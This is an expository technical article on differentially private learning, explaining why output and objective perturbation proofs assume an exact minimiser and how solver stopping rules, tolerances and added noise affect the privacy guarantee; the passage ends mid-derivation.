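# Differentially private learning with solvers that stop before the exact minimum

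## Private learning by minimising a loss

Differentially private learning means training a statistical model on personal records with a proven limit on how much the finished model can depend on any one person's record. Ordinary anonymisation gives no such limit. Das and Mishra (2024), in *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning*, recount how linkage attacks on anonymised data exposed the medical records of Massachusetts state employees in the 1990s and the viewing habits of Netflix customers in 2006. Differential privacy adds enough randomness to the computation that nobody who sees the result can infer much about a single record.

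Two of the oldest ways to train a model with differential privacy are output perturbation, which adds noise to the trained model, and objective perturbation, which adds noise to the function that training minimises. The privacy proofs for both apply to the exact minimum of that function. Numerical software stops a little short of the minimum, so the model it returns differs slightly from the one covered by the proofs.

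### The privacy guarantee

Call two datasets neighbouring if both hold n records and they differ in exactly one. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set E of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

With ε = 0.5, the factor e^ε is about 1.65. If a conclusion about a person would follow from the published model with probability 10%, changing that person's record can raise the probability to at most 16.5% plus δ. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) introduced the version with δ = 0, called pure differential privacy. The δ was added later that year to allow for rare failures. It has to be very small, because a procedure that published each record in full with probability 1/n would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n,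 and would expose an average of one person per run.

The guarantee survives any later computation that does not touch the data again (the literature calls this post-processing). A trainer may round, rescale or plot a private model freely. Repeated use of the data does cost something. If a trainer runs several procedures on the same records, basic composition gives the combined outputs an ε equal to the sum of the separate ε's, and a δ equal to the sum of the δ's. For k runs at the same (ε, δ) the advanced composition theorem gives a smaller total,

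ε′ = √(2k ln(1/δ′)) · ε + kε(e^ε − 1),

in exchange for an extra δ′ on top of kδ. A hundred runs at ε = 0.1 then cost about 6.3, with δ′ = 10⁻⁶, where plain addition gives 10. Trial runs count as well: a trainer who fits five models to the data and publishes the best has used the records five times.

### Sensitivity and the Gaussian mechanism

How much noise a computation needs depends on how far one record can move its result. The sensitivity of a function f is the largest distance between its values on neighbouring datasets, Δ = max ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖, where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. The Gaussian mechanism releases f(D) plus independent normal noise of standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The textbook choice is

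σ = Δ √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε, for ε between 0 and 1.

Suppose f is the mean of 10,000 numbers, each between 0 and 1. Replacing one number moves the mean by at most 1/10,000, so Δ = 0.0001. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the formula multiplies Δ by about 10.6, so σ is about 0.00106. The published mean will typically be off in the third decimal place. If the numbers are a random sample from a larger population, sampling error alone can have a standard deviation of up to 0.005, so the noise added for privacy contributes little to the total error here.

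Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, showed that the textbook formula wastes noise when ε is small and that its 1/ε form cannot hold for arbitrarily large ε. They replaced it with an exact condition. The mechanism is (ε, δ)-private if and only if

Φ(Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) − e^ε Φ(−Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A short program finds the smallest σ that qualifies. For the mean above it is about 0.00081, a quarter less than the textbook value.

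Under both rules, if one record can move the result by more than the value used for Δ, the noise is too small and the stated ε and δ no longer hold.

### The learning problem

Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the model that has the smallest average loss on the training records, usually with a penalty on large parameters. Regularised logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no prediction, will serve as the running example. Each record is a feature vector xᵢ with ‖xᵢ‖ ≤ 1 and a label yᵢ that is +1 or −1. The model is a vector w of d parameters, and its prediction is the sign of x·w. Training minimises

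J(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ xᵢ·w)) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

The loss depends on w only through the inner product xᵢ·w, which makes this a generalised linear model. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Three properties of such functions recur in all the theory. A loss ℓ is L-Lipschitz if its value never changes faster than L times the distance travelled: |ℓ(w) − ℓ(v)| ≤ L‖w − v‖. The logistic loss with features of norm at most 1 has L = 1. An objective is β-smooth if its gradient never changes faster than β times the distance: ‖∇J(w) − ∇J(v)‖ ≤ β‖w − v‖. The second derivative of log(1 + e^(−z)) is at most 1/4, so β = λ + 1/4 works here. And an objective is λ-strongly convex if it curves upwards everywhere at least as steeply as a parabola with second derivative λ:

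J(v) ≥ J(w) + ∇J(w)·(v − w) + (λ/2)‖v − w‖².

The penalty term alone provides this curvature for any data. Notation varies between papers. For example, *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (Watkins and Arora, 2026) uses μ for λ and L for β.

Because J is strongly convex, it has a single minimiser, w*, which is the only point where the gradient is zero. Publishing w* unmodified gives no differential privacy, because w* is a deterministic function of the data. If changing one record moves w* at all, the old value has probability 1 under the first dataset and 0 under the second, so no finite ε satisfies the definition.

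### Output perturbation and objective perturbation

Chaudhuri and Monteleoni (2008), in *Privacy-preserving logistic regression*, proposed two remedies. Output perturbation applies the 2006 recipe of Dwork and colleagues to the minimiser:

1. Compute w*, the minimiser of J.
2. Take Δ = 2L/(nλ) as its sensitivity.
3. Draw a noise vector scaled to Δ and ε, and release w* plus the noise.

Each record contributes a vector of length at most L/n to the gradient, so replacing one record changes the gradient by at most 2L/n. Because the objective is λ-strongly convex, the minimiser then moves by at most 2L/(λn). With L = 1, n = 10,000 and λ = 0.01, this sensitivity bound is 0.02, two hundred times the sensitivity of the mean.

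The noise in the 2008 paper has a density proportional to exp(−ε‖η‖/Δ) at the vector η, which gives pure differential privacy. Gaussian noise gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy. Which disturbs the model less depends on the number of parameters. At ε = 0.5, the noise in the 2008 paper has an average length of 0.4 for ten parameters and 40 for a thousand. Gaussian noise from the exact condition, with δ = 10⁻⁶, has a length of about 0.5 for ten parameters and 5 for a thousand.

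Objective perturbation moves the randomness to the front:

1. Draw a random vector b.
2. Form the perturbed objective J(w) + b·w/n.
3. Compute its minimiser and release it, with no further noise.

The extra term tilts the objective by the same amount everywhere. The tilt hardly shifts the minimiser in directions where the data make J curve sharply, but it can shift it by up to ‖b‖/(nλ) in the flattest directions. Output perturbation spreads its noise evenly over all directions, which probably accounts for much of the difference in accuracy Chaudhuri and Monteleoni reported. On 17,500 artificial points in ten dimensions, which a plane could separate perfectly, objective perturbation misclassified 14% of test points and output perturbation 30%, though results varied widely between the five test folds. Ordinary logistic regression made almost no errors.

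The 2008 paper drew b with density proportional to exp(−ε‖b‖/2) and claimed ε-differential privacy for any λ. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate, 2009; journal version 2011) corrected an error in the argument for this guarantee, which was too strong, and extended both procedures to other losses. The corrected procedure first subtracts 2 ln(1 + c/(nλ)) from ε, where c bounds the second derivative of the loss, and uses the remainder in place of ε when drawing b. For logistic regression, c = 1/4. With n = 10,000, the deduction is 0.005 at λ = 0.01 but 0.45 at λ = 0.0001, which would leave only about 0.05 of an initial ε of 0.5. When nothing remains, the procedure strengthens the penalty and draws b using ε/2 in place of ε.

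*Private Convex Empirical Risk Minimization and High-dimensional Regression* (Kifer, Smith and Thakurta, 2012) uses a Gaussian b with variance L²(8 ln(2/δ) + 4ε)/ε² in each coordinate. This requires a small δ but improves the bound on lost accuracy by a factor of roughly √d. The paper also allows hard constraints on w and penalties without a derivative, such as the sum of absolute values in the lasso, a regression method that sets many parameters to zero. Its neighbouring datasets differ by the addition or removal of a record, while the other papers replace one, which matters when comparing published values of ε. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so an (ε, δ) guarantee for addition or removal becomes a (2ε, (e^ε + 1)δ) guarantee for replacement.

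The methods in all three papers release a result computed from an exact minimiser. The last step of objective perturbation is an "argmin", which Kifer and colleagues describe as the "(exact) minimizer". Output perturbation also starts from the exact minimiser, w*. But logistic regression has no closed formula for w*, and the 2008 experiments already relied on numerical optimisation software.

### What a solver returns

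The simplest such software runs gradient descent. It starts from some point w₀, often zero, and repeats

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η∇J(wₖ),

where η is now the step size. If η is below 1/β, every step shrinks the distance to w*, and the smoothness and convexity constants bound that distance from both sides:

(1 − ηβ)ᵏ ‖w₀ − w*‖ ≤ ‖wₖ − w*‖ ≤ (1 − ηλ)ᵏ ‖w₀ − w*‖.

In the running example, with β = 0.26 and η = 3, the right-hand factor is 0.97 per step. The bound guarantees that at most 5% of the original distance remains after 100 steps, and less than a millionth after 500. The left-hand side is zero only if the start was already w*, so even in exact arithmetic, gradient descent otherwise reaches the minimiser only in the limit.

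Most packages use a faster method, such as L-BFGS (limited-memory Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno). L-BFGS stores its last few steps and how the gradient changed along them. It uses this record to estimate the curvature of the objective and correct the direction of the next step. It usually needs far fewer iterations than gradient descent, but it also produces a sequence of improving estimates and has to stop at some point.

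According to its documentation, SciPy's widely used *minimize(method='L-BFGS-B')* stops when an iteration lowers the objective by a relative amount of at most `ftol`, when the largest component of the gradient (the projected gradient, if the parameters have bounds) is at most `gtol`, or when the number of iterations or function evaluations reaches a set maximum. None of these quantities is the distance to w*. Slow progress can trigger the first rule while the run is still some distance from the minimum. The second rule limits each component separately, so the Euclidean length of the gradient can be as large as √d times `gtol`. A limit on iterations doesn't bound the accuracy without a convergence theorem.

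Users rarely see these details. scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression*, which many Python programmers try first, uses L-BFGS by default with a tolerance of 0.0001 and at most 100 iterations. Its documentation warns that repeated fits to the same data can give slightly different results because part of the underlying code selects features at random. It recommends a smaller tolerance if that happens. A strongly convex objective has one minimiser, so at most one of two different results can be exact.

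Stopping a solver before the exact minimum seldom matters for prediction, but it can matter for privacy, because an output close to a private one is not necessarily private. For example, a procedure might publish someone's salary divided by k. As k grows, the output tends to zero, which reveals nothing, but at every finite k a reader can multiply by k and recover the salary. Kifer and colleagues proved that if every procedure in a convergent sequence is differentially private, so is the limit. That result does not apply to a solver whose privacy theorem covers only the limit, because the user publishes a member of the sequence. Watkins and Arora describe the same mismatch for objective perturbation, where the classical proof concerns the exact perturbed minimiser but the optimiser returns a finite iterate. The proof therefore leaves open what is guaranteed about the model the user releases.

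## Why the proofs need the exact minimum

The privacy proofs for output perturbation and objective perturbation both rely on the gradient of the objective being zero at the exact minimiser. The proof for output perturbation uses this to bound how far one record can move the minimiser, and the proof for objective perturbation uses it to calculate the noise from the released model. A small solver error loosens the bound only slightly, but it can make the noise impossible to calculate.

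### How far one record can move the minimiser

Chaudhuri and colleagues derive the sensitivity 2L/(nλ) in a few lines. Let D and D′ differ only in their last record, with objectives J and J′ and exact minimisers w* and v*. The objectives share the penalty and n − 1 of the loss terms, so at every point w

∇J′(w) − ∇J(w) = (1/n)(∇ℓ′(w) − ∇ℓ(w)),

where ℓ is the loss on the last record of D and ℓ′ is the loss on its replacement. As before, this difference has length at most 2L/n.

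Now evaluate this at v*. There ∇J′ is zero, which leaves ‖∇J(v*)‖ ≤ 2L/n. In other words, the minimiser for one dataset is nearly a minimiser for the other. Strong convexity turns this small gradient into a small distance. Writing the strong convexity inequality once from w* to v* and once from v* to w*, and adding the two, gives

(∇J(v*) − ∇J(w*))·(v* − w*) ≥ λ‖v* − w*‖².

Since ∇J(w*) is also zero, the left-hand side is at most (2L/n)‖v* − w*‖. Dividing both sides by λ‖v* − w*‖ gives ‖v* − w*‖ ≤ 2L/(nλ).

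No smaller bound holds for every loss. The linear loss −y x·w has L = 1, and its minimiser is (1/(nλ)) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. Flipping the label of a record with ‖x‖ = 1 therefore moves the minimiser by exactly 2/(nλ).

The rest of the proof concerns only the noise. If the procedure releases u, the noise must have been u − w* under D and u − v* under D′. The lengths of these two vectors differ by at most Δ = 2L/(nλ), so a noise density proportional to exp(−ε‖η‖/Δ) differs between them by a factor of at most e^ε. This bound holds at every u, so integrating over any set of outputs gives ε-differential privacy.

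### From the released model back to the noise

Objective perturbation releases the minimiser w of J(w) + b·w/n. The gradient of this perturbed objective is zero at w, so

b = −n∇J(w) = −nλw − Σᵢ ∇ℓᵢ(w).

For a given dataset, this equation, the noise equation, assigns exactly one noise vector b to each model w. Strong convexity ensures that each b also has exactly one minimiser. Noise vectors and released models therefore correspond one to one, so anyone who knew the dataset could use the released model to compute the exact noise vector that the procedure had drawn.

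This pairing gives a formula for the probability density of the released model. When a smooth one-to-one map stretches a small region to twice its volume, the density there halves. The stretching factor from w to b is the absolute determinant of the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of b with respect to w. Differentiating the noise equation gives −n∇²J(w) for that matrix, so with ν for the noise density,

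p(w | D) = ν(−n∇J(w)) · det(n∇²J(w)).

To prove ε-differential privacy, it is enough to show that p(w | D)/p(w | D′) is at most e^ε for every w and every pair of neighbouring datasets. This ratio is the product of a ratio of noise densities and a ratio of determinants.

To compare the noise densities, let b and b′ be the vectors that the noise equation assigns to the same w under D and D′. The penalty and the shared records cancel, leaving b′ − b = ∇ℓ(w) − ∇ℓ′(w), which has length at most 2L. In the corrected procedure for losses with L = 1, the density of b is proportional to exp(−ε′‖b‖/2), where ε′ = ε − 2 ln(1 + c/(nλ)). The lengths of b and b′ differ by at most 2, so their densities differ by a factor of at most e^ε′.

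The deduction pays for the determinants. Write A for n∇²J(w) under D. The penalty contributes nλ to A in every direction. In a generalised linear model each record contributes curvature only along its own feature vector, and at most c of it. Replacing a record therefore changes A by a matrix E of rank at most two, and

det(A + E)/det(A) = (1 + μ₁)(1 + μ₂),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the only eigenvalues of A⁻¹E that can differ from zero. Chaudhuri and colleagues show that this product is at most (1 + c/(nλ))². Its logarithm is the deducted amount, so the two ratios multiply to at most e^ε.

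The deduction is larger than necessary. Watkins and Arora compare both determinants with the determinant for the penalty and the n − 1 shared records alone. Adding one record multiplies that determinant by a factor between 1 and 1 + c/(nλ), so the determinants for D and D′ differ by a factor of at most 1 + c/(nλ), rather than its square. For logistic regression with n = 10,000 and λ = 0.0001, the deduction falls from 0.45 to 0.22. If the initial ε is 0.5, this leaves 0.28 instead of 0.05.

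Objective perturbation also needs a smoother loss than output perturbation, because the Jacobian determinants in its proof involve second derivatives, while the output perturbation proof uses only first derivatives. The hinge loss of support vector machines has a corner, so Chaudhuri and colleagues replace it with a smooth curve that extends a distance h to either side, which gives c = 3/(4h). With h = 0.1, n = 10,000 and λ = 0.01, the original deduction is 0.14, compared with 0.005 for logistic regression.

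Gaussian noise needs a different argument for the noise densities, because their ratio has no upper limit. Redberg, Koskela and Wang (2024), in *Improving the Privacy and Practicality of Objective Perturbation*, work it out for the addition or removal of one record with features x. For a generalised linear model with ‖x‖ ≤ 1, the logarithm of the noise ratio is at most

L²/(2σ²) + (L/σ²)|b·x|.

The product b·x is normally distributed with standard deviation at most σ, so large values are rare and δ can cover them. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the classical formula for the noise gives σ ≈ 21.7 when L = 1. The logarithm then exceeds 0.25, half of ε, with a probability below one in ten million. The vector b enters this bound through the noise equation, so the Gaussian proof also applies only to the exact minimiser. (Earlier proofs had overlooked that b and the minimiser depend on each other, an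 error that Redberg and colleagues corrected.)

Their determinant term is −ln(1 − c/(nλ)), which is defined only if nλ is larger than c. *Differentially Private Learning Beyond the Classical Dimensionality Regime* (2024) extends the analysis to any positive λ. Both analyses still require a zero gradient.

### Where the proof fails

Suppose the solver stops at a point ŵ where the perturbed objective still has gradient r. The noise equation becomes

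b = nr − n∇J(ŵ).

The proof fails at this line because the leftover gradient r depends on the dataset, the noise and the path the solver took, and the released model does not determine it. Two different noise vectors may now lead to the same ŵ, and some points may not be reachable from any noise vector. Without a one-to-one pairing between noise vectors and released models, the density formula is not justified.

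Even if the pairing still holds, both ratios change. The two noise vectors for the same output can now differ by up to 2L + 2n‖r‖, where ‖r‖ is the larger of its values under the two datasets. With n = 10,000, a leftover gradient of length 0.0001 shifts b by 1. If L = 1, the largest possible difference then grows from 2 to 4, and the bound on the noise ratio grows from e^ε′ to e^(2ε′).

A stricter tolerance would fix that part but not the determinants, which now include the derivatives of r with respect to ŵ. Limiting the length of r does not limit its derivatives. For example, a sawtooth curve can stay below 0.0001 and still be arbitrarily steep.

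The pseudocode in the 2011 paper labels the output of both procedures "Approximate minimizer". The label means that the private model approximates the ordinary one because of the added noise, not that the solver may stop early.

### Noise after the solver, noise before it

In output perturbation the solver finishes before the program adds the noise. If the returned points lie within a distance e of the exact minimisers for D and D′, the triangle inequality puts them at most

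2L/(nλ) + 2e

apart. The rest of the proof goes through with this larger sensitivity. It never inverts or differentiates the solver, so the error may be erratic, and it may even depend on the sensitive record, as long as it stays below e. In the running example with λ = 0.01, an error of 0.001 raises the sensitivity from 0.02 to 0.022. A trainer who ignored the error and kept the old noise could prove only ε = 0.55 where the documentation promised 0.5.

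Objective perturbation adds noise to the objective before the solver runs. The released model is the exact perturbed minimiser, which is private, plus an error that may depend on both the data and the noise. The method adds no further noise to mask that error.

Redberg and colleagues give an example in which the two methods differ only by the solver's error. It has a single record x with the linear loss x·w and, for simplicity, a penalty of ‖w‖²/2. The exact minimiser of the perturbed objective is −(x + b) with the record and −b without it. Apart from the sign, this is the Gaussian mechanism applied to x, so exact objective perturbation gives the same privacy here as adding the noise at the end. Redberg and colleagues use the example to show that no analysis of objective perturbation can guarantee more privacy in general than the Gaussian mechanism with sensitivity L and noise σ.

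### Two solvers that destroy privacy

The one-parameter version of this example shows how much damage an error can do. Let s be the total contribution of the data. The perturbed objective is then w²/2 + (s + b)w, and its exact minimiser is −(s + b).

A solver could find this minimiser and then round it. It rounds to the nearest multiple of γ if Alice's record is in the dataset, and to the nearest odd multiple of γ/2 if another record replaces hers. The rounding error is at most γ/2 and the curvature is 1, so the leftover gradient is also at most γ/2 and the result passes a stopping test with gradient tolerance γ. With γ = 0.001, anyone who sees a released value of 1.234 knows that Alice's record is present, while 1.2345 means that it is absent. The two sets of possible outputs don't overlap, so no (ε, δ) guarantee with δ below 1 can hold.

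Making γ smaller does not help, as long as the release includes enough digits. In output perturbation the same solver would be almost harmless, because it would raise the sensitivity by at most γ and the noise added afterwards would make the two grids hard to tell apart. The solver is contrived, but it rules out any theorem that derives the privacy of a stopped run from the size of the error alone. A valid theorem has to use more information about the solver, or the procedure has to add more noise.

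Watkins and Arora give a counterexample with ordinary gradient descent. The only unusual feature is the starting point, which is a multiple of the noise vector. In the one-parameter problem, start at w₀ = b and take one step of size 1/2. The gradient at the start is b + (s + b) = s + 2b, so

w₁ = b − (s + 2b)/2 = −s/2.

The noise has cancelled, so anyone who knows the procedure can multiply the released number by −2 and obtain s exactly. The exact minimiser, −(s + b), would have kept the noise. Two neighbouring datasets with different values of s give different outputs with certainty, so again no δ below 1 is enough.

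Watkins and Arora show that whatever positive multiple of the noise the solver starts from, and however many steps it takes, some permitted step size cancels the noise completely. For a start at b and 100 steps, that step size is about 0.0069, and the release is still −s/2.

This second failure is easier to detect than the one caused by the rounding solver. The noise disappears from the output only if the run ends at a distance from the exact minimiser about equal to the size of the noise. In the one-step example the leftover gradient is b + s/2, which a strict gradient test would normally reject. A program that runs a fixed number of steps without testing the gradient would not catch the failure. It could also start at a multiple of the noise by accident, for example by resetting its random number generator to the same seed before drawing the initial weights and again before drawing b.

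### When an early stop does no harm

Neither counterexample shows that stopping early always destroys privacy. A solver that takes zero steps from a fixed public starting point returns that point whatever the data are, and so reveals nothing. In the one-parameter problem, the effect of a single step of size 1/2 depends on where the run begins:

| Starting point | Released after one step | Compared with the exact minimiser |
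|---|---|---|
| 0, fixed in advance | −(s + b)/2 | Equally private |
| −s, the model trained without noise | −s − b/2 | Half as much noise |
| b, the noise itself | −s/2 | No noise |

Starting from 0, the solver reaches −(1 − 2⁻ᵏ)(s + b) after k steps. The gradient, w + s + b, depends on the data only through the sum s + b, which is already private, so everything the solver does with it is post-processing. For any k ≥ 1, a reader can rescale the result to the minimiser, −(s + b), and back, so the result is exactly as private as the minimiser, however far apart they are.

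Starting at −s is a more realistic mistake than starting at b. Programmers often save time by starting a new fit from an earlier one (a warm start). If the earlier fit had no privacy protection, the noise enters the model only gradually as the solver moves away from that fit. A stopping test can make this worse, because if b is smaller than the tolerance, the run ends immediately and releases −s with no noise.

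In logistic regression the data also affect the curvature, so the gradient no longer depends on the data through a single noisy sum. Watkins and Arora still prove that gradient descent on generalised linear models is private if it starts from a fixed public point and the number of steps is fixed in advance and large enough.

The privacy guarantee can fail even from a public starting point if the solver's stopping time depends on the data. Suppose s = 0 and replacing one record raises the curvature of the one-parameter objective from 1 to 1.1. (A loss of 0.05w² near zero that straightens out further away would do this and still satisfy the conditions of the classical theorem.) The solver starts at 0, takes steps of size 1/2, and stops as soon as the gradient is at most γ in size.

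With curvature 1, the first step leads to −b/2 and leaves a gradient of b/2. The run stops there only if |b| ≤ 2γ, so a value released after one step is never larger than γ. Longer runs always end beyond 1.5γ, so no output has a size between γ and 1.5γ. With curvature 1.1, the first step leaves a gradient of only 0.45b, so the run can stop there with |b| as high as 2.22γ and release a value as large as 1.11γ. An output of size 1.05γ is therefore possible under the dataset with curvature 1.1 but not the one with curvature 1, which rules out pure differential privacy for every ε. When γ is small compared with the noise, such outputs are rare and a small δ would account for them, but the classical guarantee has δ = 0.

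Some papers make a stronger claim than this evidence supports. *Privacy Loss of Noise Perturbation via Concentration Analysis of A Product Measure* (2025) states that traditional objective perturbation attains differential privacy only at the exact minimum. Taken literally, the claim is contradicted by the run from 0 in the table. Iyengar, Near and colleagues, in *Towards Practical Differentially Private Convex Optimization* (2019), also write that the method provides privacy only if its output is the exact minimum. Bassily, Feldman and colleagues, in *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Optimal Rates* (2019), write more carefully that the guarantee "is given only when the output is the exact minimizer".

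More computing time does not always bring a solver to the exact minimum. Kifer, Messing and colleagues (2020) point out in *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* that the exact minimiser may not have rational coordinates, in which case no finite-precision program can return it. They conclude that the privacy analysis must account for the solver's inaccuracy. An ε taken from the classical theorem is unproved for a model whose solver stopped before the exact minimum. It may still be correct, but establishing that requires a separate proof for that solver or additional noise.

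## Choosing a stopping rule and enlarging the noise in output perturbation

Output perturbation can use an inexact solver if the trainer scales the noise to 2L/(nλ) + 2e, where e is an upper bound on the solver's distance from the exact minimizer for every dataset. Descriptions of the method often leave out the solver's error. *Privacy Loss of Noise Perturbation via Concentration Analysis of A Product Measure*, for example, defines the method as adding noise to the optimal solution.

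When the objective is strongly convex, the length of the gradient at the solver's current point bounds that point's distance from the minimiser. The solver can compute this gradient, but it cannot measure the distance directly because the minimiser is unknown.

### From the gradient to a distance

Let ŵ be the point the solver returns and w* the exact minimiser. The inequality that limited the effect of one record also applies to these two points:

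(∇J(ŵ) − ∇J(w*))·(ŵ − w*) ≥ λ‖ŵ − w*‖².

Since ∇J(w*) is zero, the left-hand side is at most ‖∇J(ŵ)‖ ‖ŵ − w*‖. Dividing by λ‖ŵ − w*‖ gives

‖ŵ − w*‖ ≤ ‖∇J(ŵ)‖/λ.

A solver that stops only when the gradient norm is at most γ, the gradient tolerance, is therefore within γ/λ of the minimiser.

The objective gap gives a similar bound. By strong convexity, J(ŵ) ≥ J(w*) + (λ/2)‖ŵ − w*‖². If J(ŵ) lies at most τ above the minimum, then

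‖ŵ − w*‖ ≤ √(2τ/λ).

The gap is harder to use as a stopping rule because J(w*) is unknown. Cortild and Cartis (2026), in *Quadratic Objective Perturbation*, rely on this bound for a variant of objective perturbation that adds a random quadratic term. They note that the gap is impractical as a stopping rule and supply a computable test that guarantees a small enough gap. For an unconstrained smooth objective, the gradient can serve as that test, since the gap is at most ‖∇J(ŵ)‖²/(2λ). Substituting this value into the square root gives ‖∇J(ŵ)‖/λ again, so bounding the gap first gives no improvement when the gradient is available. The gap is still useful because many convergence theorems bound it and not the gradient.

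The effect of a gradient tolerance depends on the norm the solver uses and the scale of the objective. With 100 parameters, setting SciPy's `gtol` to 10⁻⁴ allows a gradient with a Euclidean norm of 10⁻³, which at λ = 0.01 means a distance of up to 0.1 from the exact minimum. Some software minimises the sum of the losses instead of their average, which multiplies the gradient by n. For 10,000 records, a tolerance of 0.01 on the sum is equivalent to 10⁻⁶ on the average.

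### Numbers that do not bound the error

Many programs stop when the parameters barely change from one iteration to the next. In gradient descent the change is η‖∇J(w)‖, so it can be small because the gradient is small or because the step size η is. A change of 10⁻⁶ implies a gradient norm of about 3.3×10⁻⁷ if η = 3, but 10⁻³ if η = 0.001. In the second case, with λ = 0.01, the parameters could be 0.1 away from the minimiser. Someone who knows η can calculate the gradient norm from the change, but L-BFGS chooses a new direction and step length at every iteration, so a short move doesn't bound the gradient by itself. A small decrease in the objective doesn't either.

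A validation score is even less informative. Doubling every parameter of a linear classifier leaves the sign of x·w unchanged for every x, so w and 2w have the same accuracy even though they are ‖w‖ apart. If the validation set contains personal records, the privacy budget must also cover their use in computing the score.

A "converged" flag may mean only that progress had become slow. The safe course is to ignore the flag and compute the Euclidean norm of ∇J at the vector that will receive the noise, after any conversion to lower precision. This takes one more pass over the data. (Rounding in the computed gradient needs a small allowance of its own.)

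### The corrected sensitivity

With e = γ/λ, the corrected sensitivity is

2L/(nλ) + 2γ/λ.

The solver's error counts twice because differential privacy compares runs on two neighbouring datasets, and each run has its own error. Suppose the model has one parameter and the exact minimisers are 0 and 0.02. If the error can be as large as 0.0001, the solver might return −0.0001 for one dataset and 0.0201 for the other, which are 0.0202 apart. It is easy to add the error only once because the trainer sees only one of these runs. A smaller correction requires knowing how the two errors are related, as in proofs that bound the sensitivity of the iterate.

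The formula is equivalent to 2(L + nγ)/(nλ), so the solver's error has the same effect as raising L by nγ. The relative increase in noise is nγ/L for any λ. To keep the increase to 1%, the trainer sets γ = 0.01 L/n. Larger datasets need stricter tolerances because each record has less influence on the exact minimiser, while the solver's error does not shrink unless the trainer lowers γ.

In the running example (n = 10,000, L = 1, λ = 0.01), a tolerance of γ = 10⁻⁴ allows an error of 0.01 in each run and doubles the sensitivity from 0.02 to 0.04. With γ = 10⁻⁶ the error is at most 0.0001 and the sensitivity rises by 1%, to 0.0202. A stopping rule based on the objective gap needs τ = 5×10⁻¹¹ for the same 1% increase, because √(2 × 5×10⁻¹¹/0.01) = 10⁻⁴.

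Lowy and Razaviyayn (2021), in *Output Perturbation for Differentially Private Convex Optimization with Improved Population Loss Bounds*, give a formula for what the noise costs in accuracy. For a β-smooth objective and the noise that gives pure differential privacy, it raises the average value of J by at most

(β/2) · d(d + 1)Δ²/ε²,

where d is the number of parameters and Δ the sensitivity used. The cost grows with the square of Δ, so doubling the sensitivity can quadruple it. For ten parameters, ε = 0.5 and β = 0.26, the formula gives:

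| Solver | Sensitivity used | Average extra loss, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Exact minimiser | 0.0200 | 0.023 |
| γ = 10⁻⁶ | 0.0202 | 0.023 |
| γ = 10⁻⁵ | 0.0220 | 0.028 |
| γ = 10⁻⁴ | 0.0400 | 0.092 |

For comparison, a model with all parameters at zero has a logistic loss of about 0.69.

### Fixing the tolerance in advance

The trainer must choose γ without looking at the data. It may depend on n, L and λ if these are fixed beforehand, but not on how close the solver got to the minimum. Suppose a program measures the final gradient and uses its size as γ when setting the noise. If the gradient is 10⁻⁶ with Alice's record and 10⁻⁴ without it, the noise is almost twice as wide without her record. Very large noise values are then far more likely without it, and the ratio of the two densities grows without limit, so no finite ε holds.

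The solver's path to the tolerance may depend on the data, because the proof uses only the distance between the final points. For example, the solver can take 20 iterations on one dataset and 2,000 on another. Unlike in objective perturbation, it can also safely start from an earlier model that had no privacy protection, because the program adds all of the noise afterwards. The trainer should not publish the iteration count, final loss or final gradient norm from the solver's log, because they depend on the data and the noise on the model does not protect them.

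Privacy is harder to protect when the solver stops before it reaches γ. If it fails with Alice's record and succeeds without it, an error message distinguishes the two datasets with certainty, so the privacy guarantee fails for every δ below 1. Retrying with a looser γ and more noise also reveals the failure if the trainer publishes the new settings. Replacing the failed model with a default, such as all zeros plus the usual noise, does not solve the problem, because the default may be far from the model that a successful run would have returned. If the trainer instead releases the unfinished model as though the solver had reached γ, the model's error is unbounded.

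The trainer can rule out failure by running enough steps for every possible dataset. In the running example, the gradient at w = 0 has length at most 1 for any data, a bound that Watkins and Arora also use, so the minimiser is at most 1/λ = 100 away from a start at zero. Gradient descent with step size 1/0.26 multiplies the distance by at most 1 − 0.01/0.26, or about 0.9615, at every step, so guaranteeing a distance of at most 10⁻⁴ takes 353 steps. For the logistic loss, the gradient at zero has length at most 1/2, so 335 steps are enough.

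The step count depends heavily on λ. At λ = 0.0001 the exact sensitivity is 2, and an error of 0.01 adds 1% to it. The start may now be 10,000 from the minimum, so the distance again has to shrink by a factor of a million, but each step may remove only 0.04% of it. Guaranteeing this error therefore takes about 34,500 steps.

A fixed number of gradient steps can also serve as a backup for a faster solver. The program first runs L-BFGS and tests the gradient against γ = 10⁻⁶. If the test fails, it discards the result and takes 353 gradient steps from zero. Both routes end within 10⁻⁴ of the minimiser, so a sensitivity of 0.0202 holds for both, and the published model does not need to indicate which was used. The running time could still reveal the route, so the program should use the fixed count every time if outsiders can time it.

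### Constrained problems

Some training problems restrict the parameters to a closed convex set, such as all w with ‖w‖ ≤ 1. If the unconstrained minimiser lies outside the set, the constrained minimiser lies on its boundary, where the gradient usually isn't zero. A solver that stops only when the gradient is small may then never stop. If it does stop at a point in the set, the bound γ/λ still holds.

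Constraining w to a set does not change the exact sensitivity. At the constrained minimiser, ∇J(w*)·(w − w*) ≥ 0 for every allowed w, since otherwise a small move towards w would lower the objective. Lowy and Razaviyayn use this condition to prove the sensitivity 2L/(nλ) on constrained sets, including for non-differentiable losses. The same condition keeps the distance bound √(2τ/λ) valid, as long as the solver returns a point in the set.

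For a smooth objective, a single trial step can replace the gradient test. Take a gradient step of size η ≤ 1/β from ŵ, project the result onto the nearest allowed point, and let s be the distance from ŵ to that point. The same step would leave w* where it is, and it brings any other allowed point closer to w* by a factor of at most 1 − ηλ. The triangle inequality then gives

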